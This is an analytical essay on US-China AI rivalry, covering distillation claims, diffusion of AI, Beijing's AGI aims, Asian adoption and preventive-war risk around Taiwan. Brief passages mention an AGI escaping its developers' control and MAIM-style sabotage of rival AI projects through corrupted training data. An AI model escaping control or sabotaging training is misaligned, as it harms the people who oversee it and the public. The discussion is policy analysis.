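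In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and used resellers to get round American restrictions. They also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

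The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy. That inference is weaker than the accusation that they used distillation at all. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the tens of trillions that go into a leading model, but a small amount of excellent material can matter a great deal late in training, as the Shanghai researchers hoped. The token counts therefore don't show how good the models would have been without distillation.

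Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but it could not have used them to train the original R1, which first persuaded many Americans that China was catching up.

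Chinese officials had already heard the complaint in July, at a meeting with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to action against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. The American side believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it is one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. All of these sources were anonymous and close to one side of the argument. American laboratories have since adopted Chinese methods, which makes it hard to believe that distillation explains nearly all of the narrowing.

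CNAS's *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026) warns that distillation could also leave American companies with less to spend on the next advance. The companies expect to earn back their spending on AI infrastructure from customers, but they could lose those customers to cheap models built partly on the output of American models. Distillation could then narrow the gap by slowing American progress as well as by helping China.

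### From catching up to leading

If Chinese companies depend on distillation as heavily as Washington believes, they are poorly placed to overtake, because they need a better American model to learn from. If they have instead caught up mainly through their own engineering, they threaten the American lead more, and tighter rules on distillation will do less to stop them. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

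A follower has other advantages that it loses once it catches up. It knows that a result is possible, often knows roughly how the leader achieved it, and can skip many of the experiments that failed. The leader has to run those experiments itself, which takes computing power. China should therefore find it easier to cut a lag from two years to six months than from six months to nothing. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July, but by September newer models, all from American companies, had pushed it down to ninth.

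Chinese models that copy American ones could still surpass them. The US agencies say that Chinese companies try to take the best abilities of each American model, so a model that learns from several could be more rounded than any one of them. Further training by trial and error can also take a model past those it copied in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers. This training takes a lot of computing power, so the shortage of chips would again limit China as it tried to move ahead.

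Pooling China's chips in one national project might not be enough to take the lead. The AI Futures Project assumed that China had 15% of the world's computing power and that such a project would have 10%, against 15–20% for the leading American company. It expected a modest American advantage. Epoch AI now puts China's share at about 10%, so a pooled project would have less than 10% unless that share recovers. A pooled project could still take the lead if American companies spread their chips over too many products, or if safety failures or power shortages held them back for long enough.

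A Chinese laboratory might also discover a method that uses computing power much more efficiently. For a lasting lead, it would have to keep the method secret while it trained its next model, and probably the one after that. Chinese companies would then lose some of the users and goodwill they have gained by publishing their work. The reported talks about restricting foreign access suggest that Beijing has at least considered when openness stops being useful.

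The best precedent for China overtaking is probably solar power. Americans built the first practical solar cell in 1954, and China is now the largest exporter of solar equipment. In 2025 it installed 58% of the world's new solar capacity. China took the lead by manufacturing an established technology in enormous quantities and making it cheaper each year, without having to invent its successor. To do the same in AI, China would have to mass-produce advanced chips, but export controls keep it from buying the best machines for making them.

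## The view that use matters more than invention

Solar power also suggests that a country can gain more from making and using a technology than from inventing it. Some analysts expect the same of AI. They think both countries will keep having very good models, and that power will shift towards whichever uses them in more factories, hospitals and offices. President Trump takes the opposite view. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September 2026 (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*).

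### A race without a finish line

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, thinks AI is important but doubts that it will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes his argument that Chinese models are behind American ones, but not by years, so a Chinese laboratory would probably build superintelligence soon after an American one did. America could keep its monopoly only if the first superintelligence let it disable its rivals almost at once.

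The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. So being the only country with a very powerful technology for a few years may not stop a rival from using force short of war, which is one of the dangers Taiwan faces.

Sam Roggeveen points out in his Lowy essay that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany or Japan had built the atomic bomb first. It is less clear that coming second or third made much difference in the Cold War. By the same reasoning, a lead of a few months in AI could matter little in peacetime but a good deal if a war over Taiwan had already begun.

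Alvin Graylin, who spent decades helping American companies set up technology businesses in China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Washington has misunderstood what kind of contest it is in. He thinks the United States is investing for a simple race and an arms race, while China increasingly competes in an innovation race and a platform race. A simple race has a finish line and one winner, and an arms race depends on secrecy and on denying things to the other side. In an innovation race, many competitors can win repeatedly. In a platform race, each competitor tries to get everyone else to build on its technology.

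Graylin also borrows the stag hunt from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, and it feeds both of them for a month. Either hunter can catch a hare alone, which provides food for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In Graylin's comparison, superintelligence is the stag, everyday uses of AI are the hares, and America is chasing the stag alone while China collects hares.

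The stag hunt comparison assumes that no country can build superintelligence alone, but people who expect a decisive American lead think one can. Graylin wants China involved mainly because such an AI could be dangerous to everyone. That may be a good reason to cooperate, but it doesn't show that a country acting alone would fail.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* cites a projection that American spending on computing infrastructure for AI will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. If superintelligence turned out to be unattainable, some of that spending would look foolish. But the same data centres can also run ordinary AI services, so the money also buys capacity to spread AI through the economy.

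### Iron, cotton and the rise of Britain

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, makes the historical case for this view. His argument concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. He argues that power shifts when one country's economy adopts such a technology faster than its rivals' economies do, wherever the inventors live. Many historians instead attribute a great power's rise to its early lead in a fast-growing new industry.

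Britain's industrial revolution is one of Ding's main examples. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says that the slow spread of iron machinery through the whole British economy did more to put Britain ahead of France and the Netherlands than cotton did, though cotton was the spectacular new industry and usually gets most of the credit.

Machinery could do this because one improvement in metalworking helped many trades. In the 1770s the ironmaster John Wilkinson found a way to bore cannon accurately, then used similar equipment to make cylinders for James Watt's steam engines. Those engines later pumped mines and drove mills. Each new use required people who could adapt, install and repair the machines. Ding attributes Britain's advantage to having more people with these practical skills. France had excellent scientists but fewer mechanics, and French industry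 mechanised more slowly.

Applied to AI, the theory implies that the millions of people who might use a frontier model to run a warehouse or check a building plan matter more than the few hundred who can design one. Ding told The Wire China that America is better than China at spreading key technologies. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* also expresses doubt that China has an advantage in diffusion, despite Beijing's emphasis on it.

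Graylin disagrees, noting that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million users a day. Graylin also notes that in April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models, were Chinese. But OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a popular chatbot may do little for the economy. Ding's theory is about productivity across whole industries, and counts of users and downloads can't show which country is ahead on that.

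### Is Beijing racing for AGI?

China's policy puts a lot of weight on use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70% uptake of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A phone with an AI assistant would presumably count even if its owner never used the assistant, so China could meet these targets without becoming much more productive.

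Chan (2026), a Brookings scholar, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and aren't aiming for AGI. Chan describes China as competing at once on the efficiency of its models, their adoption, and physical uses such as robots and driverless vehicles. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on computing power and AGI.

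The physical race suits China best. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. But Chan names Tesla and Google's Waymo as the leaders in driverless cars, and thinks American robotics companies have some of the best models but may struggle to manufacture at China's scale.

Other analysts think Beijing does want AGI. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, calls it a top-priority project of the Communist Party's technology planners. An AGI institute has operated in Beijing since 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry. The five-year plan of March 2026, quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, tells researchers to "explore pathways" towards AGI. The same passage calls for industry-specific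 models and for using practical applications to improve them.

Some of this disagreement is probably about timing. Most delegates at the 2024 meeting of China's legislature regarded AGI as a distant goal, according to an account quoted in AEI's *China's AI Strategy*. The Wire China reported that most influential policy advisers doubted current methods would be enough to reach it. The wording of the 2026 plan suggests that official interest has grown since then, though the word "explore" does not convey urgency.

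The two goals also overlap. American Affairs describes a Chinese school of thought that expects AGI to come from robots and vehicles learning in the physical world rather than from ever larger language models. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* finds that China supports this work both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. A subsidy for factory robots could therefore serve either purpose, and an outsider couldn't tell from the subsidy alone which one Beijing intended.

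Beijing's chip policy is more revealing. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying them. Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that Nvidia had still sold none. A government that expected AGI within two years would surely have let its laboratories buy the best chips on offer, whereas one that expected it in fifteen years might well make them wait, to give Chinese chipmakers customers.

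CNAS considered four interpretations of how far China is pursuing AGI. It concluded that none is enough alone and that China's approach is a messy, unfinished mixture of what all four describe. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. This view fits the evidence better than either Chan's flat denial or Johnson's claim that AGI is central. It also means Beijing could change its mind, perhaps quickly, if an American laboratory seemed close to achieving AGI.

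### Five routes from AGI to power

Suppose one country did build AGI first. CNAS names five ways in which that could change the balance of power, none of them automatic.

Economic growth is the most obvious route, since AGI could do the work of huge numbers of engineers, clerks and scientists. But even if an AI could design a ship in an afternoon, a shipyard would still need steel, cranes and welders to build it, so growth would depend on whatever the AI couldn't speed up. It would also depend on price, because companies will keep employing people if running the AI costs more.

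If most of the world got its news and advice from one country's models, that country's government might also be able to influence what people believed. This would work best if users had no good alternatives. If they did, those who noticed a slant could switch, although many might not notice.

New military capabilities are a third route, and an army would have to buy, test and learn to use them before they changed anything.

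The fourth route could hurt the country that develops AGI first. An AGI might pursue aims its developers never intended, or escape their control. A serious accident could weaken that country and leave a more cautious rival relatively stronger, unless the damage spread to both.

The last route CNAS describes is through domestic politics. A government that spread AGI very quickly could face millions of angry voters or protesters, and might have less attention and money for a contest in Asia. Fast diffusion, which this view treats as the source of national power, could therefore also weaken a country. Graylin cites World Bank figures that put more than 60% of American workers in jobs exposed to AI, against about 40% in China, though AI may help some of these workers instead of replacing them.

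It may not be obvious when a country has AGI. CNAS divides the future into phases based on whether neither country, one or both have it, but warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unseen. Each government would then have to guess whether the other had it.

### Whose AI does Asia use?

If use matters most, the contest includes the rest of Asia, where American and Chinese companies compete for the same customers. Some of the clearest figures come from South Korea, an American ally. *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) reports on a study of 1,845 models that Korean developers adapted from existing ones and published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026.

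| Origin of the original model | 2023 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.2% | 49.3% |
| United States | 79.5% | 35.9% |
| South Korea | – | 14.9% |

Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 46.8% of the 2026 total. These figures cover only models that developers can download and modify, so they leave out Koreans who use ChatGPT or Claude. They also count a student's experiment the same as a bank's customer-service system. They show that China has overtaken America as a supplier of downloadable models to Korean developers, but not that half of Korea's AI use is Chinese. Price is part of the reason for China's lead. One Korean official told Moon that they mainly use Chinese models for services with heavy traffic.

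Singapore's SEA-LION project, which builds models for South-East Asian languages, switched from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen, according to Ho (2026) in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*. Some teams in Japan also build on Alibaba's models, as Chan told Congress. *China's cheaper AI tokens a double-edged sword for Asian businesses* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, describes low prices as the attraction of Chinese AI across the region, but quotes experts who warn companies to consider more than price.

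American companies are stronger in cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest services in most of Asia outside China. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding abroad, mostly in poorer countries. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that American policy debates concentrate on chips, frontier models and cloud computing, the areas where America does well, and overlook markets that China could penetrate deeply.

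Governments have more say over who supplies telecom networks. India left Huawei and ZTE, China's two big equipment makers, out of its 5G trials in 2021, a year after a deadly border clash with China. Japan had already shut them out of government purchasing. In Malaysia, Sweden's Ericsson built the first 5G network, and the operator of the second chose Huawei and ZTE.

Malaysia's choice is fairly typical of much of the region. Eco-Business' *Southeast Asia and AI adoption* describes governments there as seeking some autonomy between the two powers. The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) argues that they need AI that suits local conditions, stays available and doesn't come with political obstacles. The second-best model may meet those needs.

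South Korea's government has put about 200 billion won ($151 million) into a "sovereign AI" programme to develop alternatives to foreign models, a tiny sum compared with what American companies spend. It eliminated Naver Cloud, part of one of the country's biggest internet companies, for using components from Qwen, a Chinese model. Naver Cloud had found them too useful to leave out, even though the programme was meant to replace foreign AI.

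### When dependence becomes influence

Lim and Wen write that the contest will help decide who gains leverage over countries that come to depend on each side's technology. China has founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and offers AI to developing countries as an "international public good". Many analysts regard the organization as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals.

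A supplier gains power from a customer's dependence only if it can withhold something the customer can't easily replace, so Chinese open-weight models give Beijing little leverage. If Beijing fell out with Seoul, it could not remove Qwen from Korean computers. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, according to Chan, but it is hard to see what Beijing could make Airbnb do as a result. Suppliers of closed American models have more power because they can cut off a customer at any moment, and Washington might order them to. A government worried about being cut off therefore has a reason to prefer Chinese weights.

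The Korean figures also show how easily developers switch. America's share fell by more than half in under three years, and China's could fall as fast if somebody released a better free model.

Customers would find it harder to leave if Chinese companies supplied everything, and Graylin expects those companies eventually to offer models, chips and the rest as a package. A ministry that kept its records in a Huawei data centre, with Huawei chips and maintenance engineers, would need years and a lot of money to change supplier. Telecom networks create the same sort of dependence and also raise fears of spying and sabotage. Chinese companies could also gain some leverage over model users by keeping their newest models closed after customers had built their businesses around the older ones.

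Influence over opinion is harder to judge. Chinese developers have to follow Beijing's line on subjects such as Taiwan's status, and a model could carry that line into a foreign classroom or newsroom. Users who have the weights can train some of this bias out, if they know it's there and care enough. This seems unlikely to decide whether Japan or South Korea would help Taiwan in a war, but it might make the government of a country with less at stake slightly slower to criticise a blockade.

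### What if diffusion takes years instead of decades?

The case against this view is that earlier technologies spread slowly for reasons that may not apply to AI. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor. They later gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit, which took new buildings, new managers and a lot of trial and error. A sufficiently capable AI could do much of that reorganization itself by studying how a company operates, writing the software, planning the changes and training the staff.

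*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the "extinction" doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence. Under the "replacement" doctrine, AI takes over much human work but leaves the basic rules of economics and geopolitics in place. Ding, Chan and Graylin mostly reason this way. Forecasts of a decisive American lead rest on the "dominance" doctrine, whose holders add that AI might overcome shortages of chips and energy by designing better hardware. RAND uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. If that happened, the leader in invention could become the leader in use before others could adapt.

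The Korean figures give this reply some support, since developers there changed their main supplier of models in about three years. But downloading a different model is one of the easiest kinds of adoption. Rebuilding a port or a power grid involves permits, construction and people who may not want to change, and AI can do less to speed up that work.

The diffusion view also has a problem with timing. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, its use in factories and offices will not shift the balance of power until well after 2036. For diffusion to matter much to Taiwan in the next ten years, it has to go faster than Ding's history suggests. That would require AI to be unusually good at spreading itself, which is what people who expect a decisive lead claim.

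A middle course seems more likely to me than either extreme, with AI spreading through software and office work within years and through heavy industry over decades. The United States would then probably benefit first, because it has far more chips to run AI workers. China's advantages in factories and robots would matter more later, perhaps too late to affect the balance around Taiwan by 2036.

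## The view that a shifting lead is itself the danger

Some analysts worry less about which country leads in AI than about a change of lead, which could tempt the declining country into a preventive war. Writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race to superintelligence would create a new version of this danger.

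### Why a declining state might fight now

Because war destroys things that both sides value, two governments that roughly agree on who would win should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail. A rising state may sincerely promise to be generous later, but no court can enforce a treaty between great powers, so nothing makes the state keep its promise once it is stronger. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight now, while its odds are decent, rather than bargain later from a weak position.

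A little algebra shows when it would. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever controls it. If their discount factor, d, is 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90% as much to them as the same benefit now. Controlling it forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1−d), or 10.

If the declining state fights now, it wins the whole prize with probability p1 and loses an amount c in the war, so fighting is worth p1/(1−d) − c.

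If it waits, the most its rival can do is let it have the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. By next year its chance of winning a war has fallen to p2. The rising state then has no reason to offer more than the declining state could get by fighting, p2/(1−d) − c, and d discounts that because it is a year away. Fighting therefore beats waiting when

p1/(1−d) − c > 1 + d[p2/(1−d) − c]

Suppose d = 0.9, c = 2 and p1 = 0.6. These values are illustrative and are not estimates for the United States and China.

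| Chance of winning next year (p2) | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4 | 4.15 | Wait |
| 0.30 | 4 | 1.9 | Fight |

The choice changes when p2 drops below about 0.53. In the second row, both states would still do better with a lasting deal than with war, but the rising state can't make a promise the other would believe.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose the fall from 0.60 to 0.30 takes six years, at 0.05 a year. The declining state ends up just as weak as after a faster fall, but in each of those years it does better to wait than to fight, because the rising state can always offer enough now to make up for the small loss expected next year.

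The result also changes if the war would cause very large losses. A declining state that waits keeps this year's 1 and can't get less than zero afterwards, so waiting is worth at least 1. Fighting at p1 = 0.6 is worth 6 minus the losses from the war. If those losses exceed 5, which is half the whole prize, waiting is better however far the state expects to fall. A nuclear war would cause far greater losses, so to prefer fighting, a government would have to believe it could keep the war limited.

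### Either country could be the one in decline

China would be the declining side if the American lead compounded. Beijing might expect American weapons and cyber tools to improve so quickly that it would soon have no hope of taking Taiwan, and conclude that any attempt had to come early. If China overtook the United States, Washington would be the one facing decline. It has no wish to conquer the island, so its fear of decline would probably affect its decisions in a crisis. It might break a blockade by force because it expected to face a stronger China next time.

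In the mathematical model, only one side can be in decline at a time, because the two states' chances of winning add up to 100%. Real governments can both be pessimistic, however. Beijing could look at America's computing power, and Washington at China's factories and power stations, and each could conclude that its own position will weaken relative to the other's.

Taiwan is the most likely place for either government to act on such a fear. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine America or China going to war just to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks as harmless as training a model. But the two countries already quarrel over Taiwan, keep forces in the area and have plans for a war there. The island's chip factories add to the tension, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

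Taiwan is also hard to bargain over. The declining state in the example waits only because its rival can give it the whole prize this year, but Washington can't hand Beijing an island with its own elected government. If the rival could offer only half the prize this year, waiting in the first row would be worth 3.65 instead of 4.15, and even a fall of five percentage points would lead to war. But Beijing has gone without controlling Taiwan since 1949, which suggests it has long thought its chances poor or the likely losses high. A small change in AI is unlikely to reverse that judgement.

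### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

One proposal is to stop either country from ever getting a decisive lead. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They expect governments to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and to hold back from such bids because they expect the same treatment. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

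The sabotage would start quietly, with spies reading a laboratory's messages. Hackers or bribed employees might then corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the model turned out weak and nobody could be sure why. If that failed, a government might openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre itself, and finally threaten targets unconnected with AI.

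Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, because an AI project has no good defence. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. Satellites would easily spot an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in the desert, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt China would wait for it to succeed.

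MAIM is meant to keep p2 from collapsing. It requires both sides to understand their situation, but does not require a treaty. To keep it stable, its proponents want the two governments to spell out which actions would bring which response, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They compare that last step to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which kept both nuclear superpowers vulnerable to retaliation.

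Michael Mazarr of RAND disagrees in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He points out that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so isn't believable. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack came might also be able to block it. And he thinks the nuclear comparison is backwards, because MAIM's policy is to strike first, while deterrence worked in the Cold War because neither side could gain by doing so.

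This seems right about bombing but less convincing about quiet sabotage. A reply to critics, published in AI Frontiers, observes that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare to disrupt them, because that is their job. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which gives saboteurs cover but also creates a danger that a laboratory will blame China or America for its own mistake.

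Game theory gives some support to the expectation of sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China would grow fastest if both cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. The rivalry becomes even less stable when the model includes sudden weapons breakthroughs or the option of striking first.

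*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the two countries are instead in a trust dilemma, like two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each would rather hold back as long as it believes the other will. If this is right, credible reassurance might be enough to prevent a race, while in Root's simplest game it would achieve nothing. Which game describes the real situation depends on how much each government thinks it would gain by getting ahead alone, and that cannot be learned from either model.

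Katzke and Futerman also argue that the usual case for racing undermines itself. People who want America to race say that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states put their own survival first. If both claims are true, China has a strong reason to stop America from winning, by force if necessary. Anyone who expects a decisive American lead therefore has to explain why Beijing would let it happen.

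### Scenarios for a crisis

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes how a dispute about AI could spread to Taiwan. In the story, China steals the weights of the best American model in February 2027. The US president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese laboratory, but they do little damage because China has cut its main AI data centre off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious.

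In both of the scenario's endings, the two governments reach a deal that their AIs help to negotiate, and there is no invasion of Taiwan. A story can't show how likely any of this is, but this one usefully illustrates how a crisis might start. The two governments send ships to the area because that is where each can most easily frighten the other, not because they have a new quarrel over Taiwan.

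CNAS describes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to having it, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it. The commitment problem should be worst in the second and third phases, when one side can expect the balance of power to change quickly.

Jacob Stokes's report recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes thinks the government should consider military strikes on the data centres behind a Chinese AGI, including before China had finished it. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, so there is a precedent for attacking data centres.

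Officials could well learn from an exercise that strikes on China wouldn't work or would lead to a much larger war. But Beijing would probably hear about the exercise, and Chinese officers who believed America was planning to strike would have a reason to prepare their own attack.

The report also makes a safer recommendation, that Washington prepare to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A country that expects to catch up by theft within months has much less reason to fight. Poor security at American laboratories may end the United States' lead in models, but it might also make Beijing less desperate, since China could expect to catch up by theft too.

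### When leaders would be most tempted

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to judge how strong the temptation would be. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their RAND study at length. It lists four things that matter:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well an attack would prevent it
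- what the attack would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is bound to come anyway, or that the rival will make intolerable demands once it is stronger

The algebra accounts for the expected shift and the losses from war, but it leaves out the other two considerations, both of which make war less attractive. It assumes that a war settles the matter permanently, whereas a raid on a rival's AI programme might delay it by only a year. It also assumes that the rising state will push its advantage as far as it can. If Beijing expected a stronger America to leave it alone, or Washington expected the same of a stronger China, decline would be unpleasant but not worth a war.

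Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. The risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military power, that the change will be fast, and that whoever gets AGI first will keep the advantage. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, as Ding's history of earlier technologies suggests, the country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

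They also find that a country would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is surprising because the country that is behind seems to have more to fear, but the reason may be that the leader has a better chance of winning. Suppose victory is worth 10 and war causes a loss of 4 whoever wins. If the only country with AGI has a 90% chance of winning now but only 50% once its rival has AGI too, attacking now is worth 5 to it on average and waiting is worth 1.9. A rival with a 40% chance of winning today gains nothing on average by fighting, so it does better to wait even if it expects to become weaker.

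This finding, if correct, complicates Anthropic's hope that a growing American lead would deter aggression. A lead of 12 to 24 months might well deter Beijing, but it could also tempt Washington to use force before the lead ran out. The same would be true of a Chinese lead, and Beijing might see a brief monopoly as its best opportunity to take Taiwan.

### Why Fearon doubts it

Fearon, who formulated the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would create one severe enough to justify a preventive attack. He bases his argument on nuclear weapons in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

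To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a country would need either to destroy all of the rival's weapons at once or to block almost any attack. Destroying them would mean finding every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and nobody could rehearse the operation, so even a superintelligent AI couldn't reliably estimate its chances of success. The rival could also add decoys, or smuggle nuclear devices into the attacker's cities to get round its missile defences.

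North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it because it has a small nuclear arsenal. By the same reasoning, neither America nor China could conquer the other, even if AGI made one of them many times richer. For national survival, p2 therefore hardly falls, and war would do enormous damage.

Taiwan doesn't have the same protection. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. He names Taiwan as one of the things they might bid for. He also accepts that the first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might be able to seize disputed territory, and gives the example of China using better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. So a Chinese leader who accepted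 Fearon's whole argument would have no reason to fear for China's survival, but could still fear losing the chance to take Taiwan.

Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely even if a leader believes the odds have improved. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. Faster weapons and better tracking of submarines or launchers could make that fear worse without giving either country a real ability to disarm the other.

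### What leaders believe

Leaders may not share Fearon's view of what is possible. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that peace depends on what leaders believe about AGI rather than on what it can do. A government might attack if it wrongly thought its rival was about to gain a perfect missile defence.

Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as an example of a country attacking out of desperation. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and American shipyards were building a fleet that Japan could not match. Japan's leaders knew they might lose, but they expected to grow weaker every month, so they attacked. Chinese leaders who thought they were about to lose the race to AGI for good might reason the same way.

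Beijing might not feel desperate. Mueller suggests that it could be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, learn from them, and then put it to better use. That fits China's emphasis on using AI widely and its willingness to make its own laboratories wait for Nvidia's H200s.

If beliefs matter this much, talk about AGI can itself add to the danger. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, but notes that American companies have good reason to exaggerate because they are trying to attract investment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees an awkward choice about whether to tell officials how powerful AI may become. They need to understand this, but according to the RAND study, leaders who are convinced of AI's power are the most likely to attack. Clark expects most people to favour telling officials, but doesn't think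 that settles the matter.

### Two attacks that Washington decided against

In the first two decades of the Cold War, the United States twice considered attacking a hostile country before it could build an atomic bomb, and held back both times.

From 1945 to 1949 only America had the bomb, and everyone expected the Soviet Union to get one eventually. Some American officers and politicians wanted to go to war before that happened. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the philosopher Bertrand Russell did too, although he usually proposed threatening war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic weapons. This was close to a textbook commitment problem, with a large and permanent shift in power coming and a rival that most of Washington considered aggressive.

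President Truman's government never adopted the idea. NSC-68, a secret policy paper, rejected it in April 1950, several months after the first Soviet atomic test. According to NSC-68, an atomic attack would probably not make Moscow surrender, the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and many Americans would find such a war repugnant. America had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948, so in RAND's terms an attack would have brought heavy losses and might not have worked.

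China was a much weaker opponent in 1963. Its nuclear programme alarmed President Kennedy enough that he had an envoy ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop it or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a few Chinese bombs would barely change the balance of power, and that air strikes might miss some of the facilities and would probably only delay the programme. That September, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one on 16 October.

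Less than eight years later, President Nixon visited Beijing. The hostility that had made a Chinese bomb look frightening turned out to be temporary, though nobody in 1964 could have counted on that.

Johnson's advisers made one exception. If the United States were already fighting China for some other reason, they would look closely at attacking China's nuclear sites. Mueller thinks AI could be in a similar position today. Even if a war over Taiwan began for reasons unrelated to AI, the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry, and data centres that neither would dare to bomb in peacetime could become targets within days.

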